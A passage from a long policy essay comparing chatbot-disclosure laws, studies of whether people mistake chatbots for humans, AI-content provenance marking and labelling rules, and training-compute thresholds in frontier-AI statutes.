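A person might confide every night in a general-purpose assistant sold for work and study. The assistant probably meets SB 243's definition, and the exclusion for productivity tools does not apply because people also use the assistant for other things. An adult who opened an app that everybody knows is AI has not been misled, so the developer owes that person no notice, but it must still maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content. In New York, coverage would depend on whether the assistant asks about feelings unprompted. In China, it would depend on whether "providing" emotional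 interaction means offering it or merely allowing it. The Chinese exclusion for work assistants does not settle this, since it covers only services without such interaction.

A telephone agent that handles refunds in a warm, human voice falls outside all three companion laws, but laws that apply regardless of companionship cover it. Maine requires a notice if a reasonable consumer might be misled, and the EU requires one unless it is obvious to the caller that the voice is artificial. The European Commission lists helpdesk chatbots as a case in which the EU exception does not apply.

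The third product is an AI agent that emails strangers, perhaps to negotiate a price or book a venue. Companion laws do not cover it because it has no relationship with the recipients. SB 1001 requires an intent to deceive, and its definition of "online" refers to public-facing websites and applications, which may not include email. Under the Commission's guidelines, Article 50(1) covers the agent, which should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. A label at the top of the email is one acceptable method.

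The provider may not know in advance whom an agent will contact, so under the guidelines it should build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. No notice is necessary if an employee properly reviews an email the agent drafted and sends it, but the mere possibility of human review is not enough.

### How often people take chatbots for humans

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran it with recent models. Each judge exchanged typed messages on a split screen with a person and a model at the same time, usually for five minutes, and then chose the one they thought was human. A model that judges could not distinguish from a person would be chosen half the time.

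Judges picked GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real human. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, not significantly different from chance. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that nearly 500 people took part, including undergraduates and paid online participants, and that a separate replication extended the conversations to 15 minutes. The undergraduates did slightly better, possibly because they could question each other about campus life.

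Jones and Bergen got these results by instructing the models to play a particular human character. Without such a prompt, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time and LLaMa 38%. The older GPT-4o won 21% and the 1966 program ELIZA 23%. Whether a chatbot passes for a person therefore depends heavily on the instructions its company writes, and Jones said suitable ones are relatively easy to write.

The format of the test also affects how well it represents ordinary use. The judges knew that one partner was a machine and were trying to identify it, while a customer contacting a shop usually does not suspect this. On the other hand, the judges had to choose between two conversations and had no website or company name to guide them. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, an earlier study with only one partner at a time, reported a pass rate of 77% for the machine and 71% for humans.

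#### Spoken conversation

Voice systems have been less convincing as humans than text chatbots. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds between volunteers and nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then asked 397 people to listen and judge whether one of the speakers was a machine. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

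The systems kept track of the conversation nearly as well as people did, but listeners could detect them by their regular rhythm, misplaced stress and lack of hesitation or breath sounds. The researchers had made detection harder by evening out the pauses between speakers, but the listeners were hearing recordings and could not ask questions. They made these judgments before mid-September 2025, and newer systems may do better. Still, Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (July 2026) argued that voice models approached human level on benchmarks but still fell short in real conversations.

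These results differ from the studies of voice clones, in which listeners mistook about two in five short recordings for real voices. A scam call that plays a prepared message may therefore be harder to recognise than a voice agent that has to reply. Li and colleagues also had to instruct some of the systems to conceal their identity, because in trial runs the systems often identified themselves as assistants without being asked.

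### What is left of "unless obvious"

The Commission limits the exception in Article 50(1) to cases where an average member of the audience that the provider can foresee would have "almost no doubt" that they are dealing with a machine. None of the programs in Jones and Bergen's test would qualify on their words alone. Judges picked even ELIZA as the human over a real person in nearly a quarter of its conversations, although some may have been guessing.

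The setting alone can therefore make it obvious that a user is dealing with software. Nearly all of the Commission's examples are of this kind, including coding assistants for professional developers, internal tools for trained staff, diagnostic aids for trained health workers, and characters in single-player video games, where nobody else could be playing. Robotic pets that closely resemble live ones and realistic avatars in virtual reality do not count as obvious.

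Some factors in the guidelines concern the output, such as whether a voice sounds robotic. These factors will become less useful as voice systems improve, and providers who rely on them may become legally required to disclose that a chatbot is a machine after a software update. An exception that depends on the setting is more durable, because a single-player game remains single-player when its model improves.

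The exception now almost never applies to chatbots open to the public, because the guidelines rule it out where the audience includes children, elderly people or others to whom the machine's nature is less obvious. The Commission has thus turned a perception test into a nearly general duty to disclose, with exemptions for closed professional settings and a few others. A company could still persuade the Court of Justice that an average adult recognises a website's chat window as a chatbot.

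SB 243 may lead to the opposite result. An app that advertises itself as an "AI girlfriend" does not mislead a reasonable adult about what it is, so its operator owes adults no notice, no matter how human the conversation becomes. The notice requirement matters more where the setting suggests a human, for instance if a dating site filled its empty profiles with bots that flirt for weeks. Better models do make notice necessary more often in such cases, but most companion apps are openly artificial.

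Growing public suspicion could narrow the Californian duty further. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, against 64.2% for the least familiar. If reasonable people come to assume that any unfamiliar correspondent may be a bot, an operator can argue that nobody is misled any more. The Commission anticipated this argument in its guidelines, which state that general awareness of chatbots does not mean people recognise them in a particular conversation.

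### What a notice changes

The notice in Article 50(1) is supposed to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too heavily on AI and adjust their trust. Experiments suggest that it can change behaviour a great deal, though it does not always lead to better-informed decisions.

In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in *Marketing Science* in 2019, more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from a chatbot or a skilled human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as the skilled workers. When the chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script.

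This is good evidence that people care whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, and that companies have a financial reason not to tell them. It is less clear whether the notice improved customers' judgment, because those who were told thought less of a service that was as competent as the human one. But consumers are entitled to prefer a person, and a company that hides that its chatbot is a machine keeps them from acting on that preference.

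Disclosure also reduces the comfort people take from an AI's replies. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in 2024 that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard once they learned a message came from AI. A notice may therefore weaken an emotional bond, at least at first.

Disclosure does much less against persuasion. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly founded belief with a language model that argued against it. Some participants thought they were talking to a human expert, while others knew it was AI. Confidence in the belief fell by a similar amount in both groups. The model's arguments apparently caused the drop, so telling people that a chatbot is artificial may not protect them if it argues well for something false.

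#### Users who know and bond anyway

People can become attached to software while knowing what it is. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 people in 2021 who had formed friendships with Replika, an app marketed as an AI companion. They came to value its company and being listened to without judgment, though they knew throughout that it was software.

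A notice gives these users information they already have. It is unclear whether reminders every few hours would weaken the bond, because the experiments above tested only a single disclosure. The intervals in current laws also miss many heavy users. Someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every evening receives only the initial notice, because New York requires a reminder after three hours and China after two. A reminder could also come when a user is distressed and least wants to hear that the companion is a machine.

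Legislators seem to have noticed this limit, because SB 1119 adds duties that do not depend on a child understanding what a chatbot is. By default, an operator must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day, turn off push notifications and prevent the chatbot from using old conversations in new ones. The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

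China's measures go further by prohibiting virtual partners and relatives for minors and barring providers from inducing emotional dependence in users of any age. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared the Chinese draft with the laws of New York and California, and described the American approach as letting users decide how close they want to be to a chatbot, with the law intervening only in extremes such as suicide and self-harm. SB 1119 moves California some way from that approach, but only for children.

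### The case for and against a flat duty

A flat duty would require every chatbot to identify itself, whatever its users believe. Its main attraction is that it is more certain than a perception test. The law firm Pinsent Masons criticised the Commission's draft guidelines in May 2026 because they tie "obvious" to abstract consumer-law concepts that smaller companies without lawyers will struggle to apply. Under a perception test, these companies would have to pay for legal analysis to find out whether they can omit a notice that costs almost nothing to display.

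A flat duty to disclose also doesn't change as models improve. It puts the burden on the company that deploys the chatbot, which always knows that it is a chatbot and often decides whether it will pose as a person. An investigator needs only a screenshot to prove a violation, whereas a perception test might require a survey.

One objection is that people stop reading notices they see everywhere. The Commission calls this "banner blindness" and asks providers to keep disclosures proportionate. It considers one prominent notice before the first interaction sufficient in most cases, with reminders for riskier products such as companions. Another objection, supported by Luo and colleagues' result, is that notices may put people off a service that would have helped them, such as a health helpline. It is uncertain how large this effect is today, because the experiment is old and customers with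 experience of AI reacted less strongly.

Flat duties may also make bots that break the law more convincing. If every honest chatbot announces itself, people may assume that anything without a notice is human, including the bots of fraudsters, who will not comply. This worry applies to any disclosure rule that most companies obey, including the perception-based ones. It is a reason to warn the public that a missing notice doesn't prove they have reached a human, but it hardly justifies letting legitimate companies stay silent.

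A disclosure duty can still depend on perception even when its trigger does not. New York requires its notice regardless of what users believe, but only for systems that simulate a human-like relationship, so disputes can move from whether anyone was fooled to whether the product is a companion. A duty fully independent of perception would need a scope based on what the software does, such as holding a two-way exchange with a person. The AI Act comes close to this, since the Commission excludes spam filters, translation tools and rule-based automatic replies without requiring a judgment about how human they seem.

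On present evidence, a single notice at the start of every conversation with a public-facing chatbot seems better than a reasonable-person trigger. It is simple, and it addresses the deception that the sales experiment shows is valuable to companies. The law could exempt a fixed list of settings, such as single-player games and internal tools, instead of making a general exception for obvious cases. Utah's duty to answer truthfully when asked is a useful addition because it also protects people who missed the notice. The case for repeated reminders is weaker, and rules that limit how companion chatbots behave are a more promising way to address users' attachment to them.

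## Definitions by technique and by provenance

Legislators can base a definition on the technology instead of on what viewers or users believe. Some have named the method a system uses, such as a particular kind of neural network. Others have asked whether AI made or altered an individual image, recording or text. Definitions that name a method can go out of date quickly, which the US Congress partly anticipated when it wrote one in 2020.

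### Laws that name a method

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces artificial images and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, so each has to improve as the other does. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014, and by 2019 it could produce convincing portraits of people who did not exist.

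The U.S. *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020) defines a GAN as a machine learning process in which two networks "compete against each other to become more accurate". This description is still correct, but most leading image and video generators now use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. Romero-Moreno describes this shift in *The enforced technical mandate* and notes that GANs remain common for swapping faces in live video. A law limited to GANs would therefore still cover many fraudsters who impersonate a colleague with a face swap on a video call, but it would miss most synthetic film clips.

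The 2020 Act did no damage of this kind because it only directs two federal agencies to support research and standards. Its findings also state that GANs are "not likely to be utilized as the sole technique" for credible deepfakes, and its research provisions extend to other technologies that synthesize or manipulate content. Extending a definition in this way is harder in a law that restricts speech. Hawaii's election law ended its list of techniques with "digital technology", and the judge who blocked the law criticised this catch-all. Without a catch-all, such a list goes out of date, but including one makes the other items pointless.

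#### The EU's abandoned annex

The European Commission used a much longer list in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which defined AI as software developed with at least one technique from an annex. The annex had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, together with search and optimisation methods. The draft would have let the Commission update the annex as techniques changed, but the definition was too broad. Ordinary software often uses statistics and search, so the last group could have covered a spreadsheet that fits a trend line.

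EU legislators dropped the annex and adopted a definition based on inference, close to the OECD's. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to produce a result, which may be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content. A recital excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) uses almost the same wording about inference.

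In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines that divide this definition into seven elements. One is adaptiveness, the ability to change after deployment, but the Act says only that a system "may" have it, so a model that does not learn after release can still qualify. The word "infers" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret. The Commission excludes basic data processing, such as sorting a database; chess programs that evaluate positions with hand-written rules; and simple predictions, such as using a past average price to forecast the next one.

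One exclusion mentions linear and logistic regression, statistical methods that banks have long used to predict whether borrowers will repay. The AI Act treats the credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. On a broad reading of the exclusion, a bank's scoring system would fall outside the Act if it used logistic regression, while a competitor's would fall inside it if it used a small neural network on the same data. The passage concerns systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, so a regulator could read it more narrowly. Still, the Commission has again named techniques, this time as exclusions in guidance that does not bind the courts.

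#### The Pelosi video

Even a good definition of AI leaves out fakes made with older tools. In May 2019 somebody slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to about 75% of its original speed. They also appear to have adjusted the pitch so that the voice still sounded like hers. She seemed to slur her words as if drunk, and the video drew millions of views. YouTube removed it, while Facebook left it up but showed it to fewer people.

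The slowed clip of Pelosi would not be a deep fake under the EU definition because it was made without AI. The policy on manipulated video that Facebook adopted in January 2020 would not have covered it either. That policy applied only to videos made with AI or machine learning in which people appeared to say words they had not said, and Pelosi had said every word. California's AB 2839 has a broader condition, "digitally created or modified", which does cover a slowed clip.

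Legislators have a good reason to single out AI when the duty falls on the companies that make the tools. A fairly small number of companies run the most popular generators and can build a mark into everything those generators produce. Nobody could add such a mark to the output of every video editor already in use. This reasoning does not justify singling out AI in a law that punishes deceptive content, since the Pelosi clip harmed its subject in the same way an AI-generated one would have.

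### Laws that depend on whether AI made the content

A provenance-based rule applies to an item because of how it was made. That does not change as generators improve or audiences grow warier, so the definition avoids the drift that affects perception tests. Three large jurisdictions now have such a rule.

| Law | Content | Who must act | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Audio, images, video and text | Providers of generative AI systems, whatever their size | Machine-readable marks and a way to detect them | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
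| California SB 942, amended by AB 853 | Images, video and audio | Providers with more than 1 million monthly users; later also large platforms, sites hosting AI systems, and makers of cameras and phones | Free detection tool, hidden disclosure, optional visible label; later, display of provenance data | 2 August 2026, with later phases on 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028 |
| China's labelling measures | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Generation services, platforms, app stores and users | Visible labels, hidden labels in metadata, checks by platforms | 1 September 2025 |

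#### The European Union

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark the output of their systems in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty applies whether or not the output is realistic, so the cartoon of the mayor on a dragon needs a hidden mark even though it is not a deep fake and needs no visible label. The duty also covers content that mixes human and AI work.

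The European Commission leaves out some output that the article's wording might cover, such as source code, single words and image captions, messages that only machines read, and strictly technical output that stays inside a company. The article itself exempts systems to the extent that they only help with "standard editing" or leave the input or its meaning largely unchanged. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Content made before 2 August 2026 needs no mark.

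Hidden marks do not satisfy the separate duty to label deep fakes. The Commission reasons that people should not need software to learn that a deep fake is artificial. In practice, the company that built the generator marks the file, and the business that uses the generator adds the label.

#### California

The Californian Act originally covered only companies that make generative systems. Among these, it applies only to those with over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. The Act, which does not cover text, requires them to offer a free tool for checking whether their own system created or altered an image, video or recording. They must also put a hidden disclosure in generated content and give users the option of a visible one.

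Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) describes the amendment, AB 853, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025. The amendment postponed the Act from January to August 2026 and extended it to more kinds of companies. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users must look for standard provenance data in the content they distribute and show users what they find. Sites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required disclosures. According to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, manufacturers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must embed provenance data by default from 1 January 2028.

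Each violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to TechInformed. SB 1000, a bill still pending when the Act took effect, would remove the size threshold. A threshold based on the number of users exempts small developers, but it also lets a forger avoid the Act's requirements by choosing a small generator.

#### China

China's measures distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels in the file's metadata. Services such as chatbots, voice cloning and face generation must add explicit labels, and the implicit label must identify the service that produced the content. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it.

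Platforms then choose among three labels according to the evidence. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is. If the metadata does not but the uploader has declared the use of AI, the platform describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is no such metadata or declaration but the platform finds other traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. This scale is sensible because outsiders often cannot confirm whether AI generated a file. The European and Californian rules have no comparable scale for platforms.

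### How software traces a file to its source

Whether AI made an image is a definite fact, but a viewer can rarely establish it by looking. Three kinds of evidence can help.

**Signed metadata** is a statement about a file that travels with it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other companies founded in 2021. Under this standard, when a camera, editing program or AI generator saves a file, it records what happened, such as that a named model generated the image on a certain date. It also computes a hash of the image data, a short code that changes if the data is changed. It then signs the statements and the hash together with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to a company.

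Anyone with compatible software can then check the signature and recompute the hash. If both match, the statements came from the holder of that certificate and the image has not changed since. When another compatible program edits the file, it can add a new signed package that refers to the old one, so the file builds up a history. A valid signature identifies the company that made the statements, but viewers still have to decide whether to trust it. The metadata is separate from the picture itself, so a copy of the picture can easily lose it.

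**Watermarks** are part of the content itself. Google's SynthID, for example, uses one neural network to change an image's pixels in a pattern too faint for people to notice, and a second to detect it. A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and at most points several tokens would be suitable. SynthID uses a secret key to influence which one the model picks. Over a long passage, the choices match the key more often than they would by chance. Short or purely factual answers give a weak signal because they leave little room for choice.

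**Detection software** is the only method that can work when a generator's maker has not marked its output. Developers train a classifier on many real and artificial items to tell them apart, and it then estimates the probability that a new item is artificial. But a classifier learns only the traces of the generators in its training data, so it may fail on clips from new ones, as most detectors did in the tests by Shykula and colleagues.

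#### The European code

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that in most cases no single marking technique meets all the AI Act's requirements. The Act requires solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Companies that sign the code therefore have to use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark because it cannot carry metadata, and very short text needs neither. The code makes classifiers optional.

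The code is voluntary, but it offers a simple way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed by the end of July 2026. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, observed that only C2PA fits the code's description of signed metadata, although the code does not name it. The wording of the European law is technology-neutral, but companies may converge on one standard in practice.

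Watermarks have no such common standard. IPTC pointed out that a fact-checker who finds an image that looks unmarked has to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to solve this, for instance with a public signpost to the right detector. Some cooperation has begun. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies that Google has partnered with on transparency.

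A valid signed mark from a known generator is good evidence that the content is artificial, but a missing mark is weak evidence of the content's origin, because the generator may never have added one or somebody may have removed it.

### How often the marks reach viewers

A mark helps the public only if the generator adds it, the platform keeps it and the viewer sees some sign of it. Researchers and journalists found failures at each of these points in 2025.

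Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators. They found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them and visible labels of the kind required for deep fakes in 18%. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video containing C2PA metadata to eight large social platforms. None kept the metadata intact for viewers to inspect. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and viewers had to open the description to see this.

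*Indicator*, a publication that covers online deception, ran a larger test that autumn. It posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about three in ten. Some platforms failed to label content from their own parent companies' generators.

These tests predate the European and Californian duties, so they show how little companies did voluntarily but don't measure current compliance. They also suggest where the new laws may fall short. Article 50(2) binds the makers of generators, while the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks. If platforms keep discarding metadata, a generator's maker can comply fully with European law while most viewers learn nothing from the marks. California's platform duties address this gap, but they do not start until January 2027.

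### When is a phone photo AI-generated?

The duty to mark content assumes that somebody can tell whether AI made or altered it. This is easy for the output of an image generator but harder for an ordinary photograph, as Meding and Sorge (2024) showed in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* by following one from the camera's sensor to the finished file.

Most sensors record only one colour at each point, so the camera estimates the other two. It then hides faulty pixels, reduces noise, corrects lens distortion, adjusts colours and sharpens edges. Cameras did all this before phones used AI, and no untouched original exists for comparison. AI now performs some of these steps and adds others, often without the owner's knowledge.

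Samsung's moon photos are one example. In March 2023 a Reddit user showed that some Samsung phones added lunar detail that the camera could not have captured, and the company confirmed that it used deep learning to improve such pictures. Meding and Sorge argue that the result is usually authentic, since the moon always looks much the same and the software only overcomes a technical limit. But the Reddit user had photographed a computer screen, and when the software misidentifies something else as the moon, it creates a picture of a thing that was not there. A viewer may also assume that the phone captured the rest of the frame as sharply as the moon, and wrongly conclude that objects shown without detail have none.

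Google's "Best Take" is a harder case. The phone takes a series of group photos and replaces individual faces with better ones from other shots, so that everybody smiles with open eyes. The finished picture shows a moment that never happened. Meding and Sorge conclude that such a photo may well be a deep fake, even though each smile was real and occurred within about ten seconds of the others. They argue that ten seconds is long enough for a mood to change, for instance if the group laughs at a joke at one person's expense and that person stops smiling.

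Whether the phone's maker has to mark the photo depends instead on whether Best Take counts as "standard editing". Combining several exposures is not enough to make an edit non-standard, because panoramas and high-contrast photos have long done that. Using AI is not enough either, or the exemption would be meaningless. Meding and Sorge think that Best Take goes further than earlier composites because it deliberately alters part of the picture and selects for facial expression. Google also marketed it as a special feature, which suggests that it is not standard.

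#### Pixels or meaning

The Act's other exemption covers systems that do not substantially alter the input data "or the semantics thereof". Meding and Sorge tested this wording by making two edited versions of the same photo. They added a pistol to one and slightly changed the brightness around a hand in the other. The two edits were exactly the same size by a standard measure of average pixel change. A company could therefore argue that inserting the pistol did not substantially alter the data and that no mark was necessary. Meding and Sorge recommended that legislators delete the reference to input data and keep only the test of meaning.

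Legislators did not do so, but the Commission's 2026 guidelines have much the same effect. Under the guidelines, whether an alteration is substantial depends on whether it affects the content's "meaning, style or intent", and they include enough examples to classify most phone features.

| Edit | Mark needed under the Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| Reducing noise, correcting colour, levelling the horizon | No |
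| Blurring or deleting the background | No |
| Filling in the edges to fit another format | No |
| Adding colour to a black-and-white photo | No |
| Adding detail to the moon | Unclear: it resembles sharpening, but the detail was not in the original |
| Removing a passer-by | Only if this changes the meaning and substance |
| Best Take | Probably yes, as a face replacement |
| Changing somebody's body shape or skin colour | Yes |

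While drafting, the Commission changed which content must be marked, although the Act's wording stayed the same. The law firm Covington summarised the earlier version as requiring marks for colourised photos and AI translations, both of which the final version exempts. Companies that had begun to build marking into translation software learned only in July, weeks before the duty began, that they did not need it.

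If a parent uses Best Take at a birthday party, Google would probably have to add a hidden mark, but the parent would not have to label the picture, because the duty to label does not apply to personal use. A newspaper that used the same feature on a photo of ministers leaving a tense meeting would have to consider whether the picture falsely appeared authentic, and a smile taken from a shot ten seconds earlier or later could matter a great deal to the answer.

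### Meta's "Made with AI" labels

In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, turned hidden marks directly into public labels. In February of that year the Oversight Board, the panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticized the company's 2020 policy as incoherent. The policy covered only AI-made video that showed people saying things they had not said. The Board was considering a clip of President Biden with his adult granddaughter, edited without AI to make a harmless gesture look like groping.

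Meta responded by labelling far more content. From May 2024 it put a "Made with AI" label on posts whose files contained industry-standard signals of AI use or whose uploaders declared it. The edited Biden clip that prompted the change contained no such signals, so it would not have received the label.

The label appeared on real photographs. Photographers complained that Meta was describing their work as AI-made after they had used an editing program to remove a speck or retouch a small area. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on a picture of a basketball game and suspected that a cropping tool had caused it. The signals were accurate in that software with AI features had been used on the files. Meta's mistake was to use the same wording for retouched and invented photos, although the industry's metadata vocabulary has separate terms for them.

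Meta changed the label to "AI info" in July 2024. In September, after four months of complaints, it moved the label into a menu for content that people had only edited with AI and kept it visible for AI-generated content. European legislators had already tried to write this distinction between editing and generation into Article 50(2).

### Does the category survive?

The case against it starts from how common AI editing has become. If AI software processes nearly every photo before it leaves the phone, a "touched by AI" label would apply to nearly every photo and give people little useful information. Meta made a version of this argument when it signed the European code in July 2026. According to PPC Land, the company warned that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people". Meta has an interest in fewer duties, but its experience in 2024 supports the point.

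The exemptions that keep the category narrow also make it less technical. Whether an edit changes the "meaning, style or intent" of a picture depends on how people read it, so borderline cases still require a perception test. What counts as "standard" editing depends on what editors usually do, and the Commission refers to conformity with "sectoral practices". If replacing a dull sky becomes as routine as correcting the colour, companies will argue that it has become standard. The definition would then change over time, even though the way a given picture was made is fixed.

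Defenders of these definitions can reply that many cases are clear even if some are borderline. A video generated from a written prompt is AI-generated, and a photo with the noise reduced is not, at least for legal purposes. The harm from an overly broad definition also depends on the duty it triggers. A hidden mark on a retouched photo barely affects the photographer, whereas a public label can damage the photographer's reputation. EU law already reflects this difference by requiring hidden marks on a wide range of content and visible labels mainly on deep fakes.

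For text, the EU also considers who is responsible for the content. Publishers must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. An article that a model drafted and an editor checked therefore needs no public label. The same rule could work for many edited photographs, at least those in newspapers, but it would help little with anonymous posts.

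Another response is to record the history of genuine content instead of trying to detect all artificial content. C2PA metadata can show that a camera took a picture and how people edited it afterwards. Google's Pixel 10 phones have attached such records to their photos since 2025, and California's rules for cameras and phones will make this routine from 2028. With these records, nobody has to decide whether a photo is AI-generated, because a viewer can see, for example, that somebody brightened the sky and replaced one face.

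People may come to distrust photos that lack a provenance record. Billions of authentic photos predate the standard, and a witness to police violence may remove the metadata for safety. A court or platform that treated a missing record as a sign of forgery would penalise the people who took such photos and help anyone who wanted to dismiss real evidence.

The broad category of content touched by AI is therefore already of little use for public labels. The narrower category of content that AI generated, or whose meaning AI changed, is worth keeping, and it is more valuable now that people are worse at spotting fakes. Where this category ends will remain a matter of judgment, so regulators will have to keep publishing and revising examples, as the Commission has promised to do.

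## Training compute as a legal line: the counting and the statutes

Provenance definitions apply to individual images and recordings, while laws on frontier models apply a technical definition to the model itself. Nearly all of these laws rely on the model's training compute. The total depends on which computation the law counts, and the statutes either differ on this or don't specify it.

### Why legislators chose compute

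*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the main argument for using compute, which starts from a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute tend to have a lower loss, meaning smaller errors in predicting data. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage when someone misuses them or when they fail people who rely on them. None of these links is exact, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

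They still prefer training compute to closer measures of risk for practical reasons. Developers know the amount early enough for a law to require good security during the run, and it is hard to game. A company might adjust a model to score just below a benchmark limit without losing much ability, but cutting compute while keeping the same algorithms produces a weaker model. Cloud providers can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. And because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out small developers without a separate exemption. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip rental and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

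Heim and Koessler want legislators to use training compute only as a first filter, to decide which models a developer must report and test. The test results should then determine which safeguards a model needs. They point out that the EU's Digital Services Act uses audience size in this way, by requiring platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks.

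Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, questioned in 2024 whether compute tracks risk well enough to be useful. That year Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. Treating the threshold as a first filter partly answers these objections. If the law requires only a notice or a report, including a harmless model by mistake does little harm. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the later tests, so regulators have no chance to correct that mistake.

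### Counting the operations

Training compute is a total number of operations, but people often confuse it with a speed. The text of SB 53 does not contain this error, but the bill's legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explains FLOP as floating-point operations "per second". So does *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. No computer comes near 10^26 operations per second, so the law would cover nobody if its threshold were read that way.

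The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two ways to estimate the total. The first works from the design of the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens. For these models, training compute is roughly

6 × active parameters × training tokens.

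The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. The formula leaves out some work that depends on the length of the text the model reads at once, but in a large model this is a small share of the total.

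Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model it released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion), nearly four times the EU's threshold for the most advanced models and 38% of California's.

DeepSeek-V3, released later that year, has more parameters but used far less compute. Its "mixture of experts" design sends each token through only a few parts of the network, so only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, and the model would wrongly appear to be far above the threshold.

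The second method works from the hardware:

number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H100, a processor common in AI training. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 operations. On the same assumptions, a developer would need to run 25,000 of these chips for about three months to reach 10^26.

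Outsiders can often find out how many chips a developer used and for how long, but they usually have to guess the utilisation. If the true utilisation in the Commission's example were 35%, the total would fall to 4.6 × 10^23. Developers can measure utilisation, and some now publish it. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, breaks down their compute using the Commission's hardware method and uses utilisation measured in training runs to estimate the total for the largest model.

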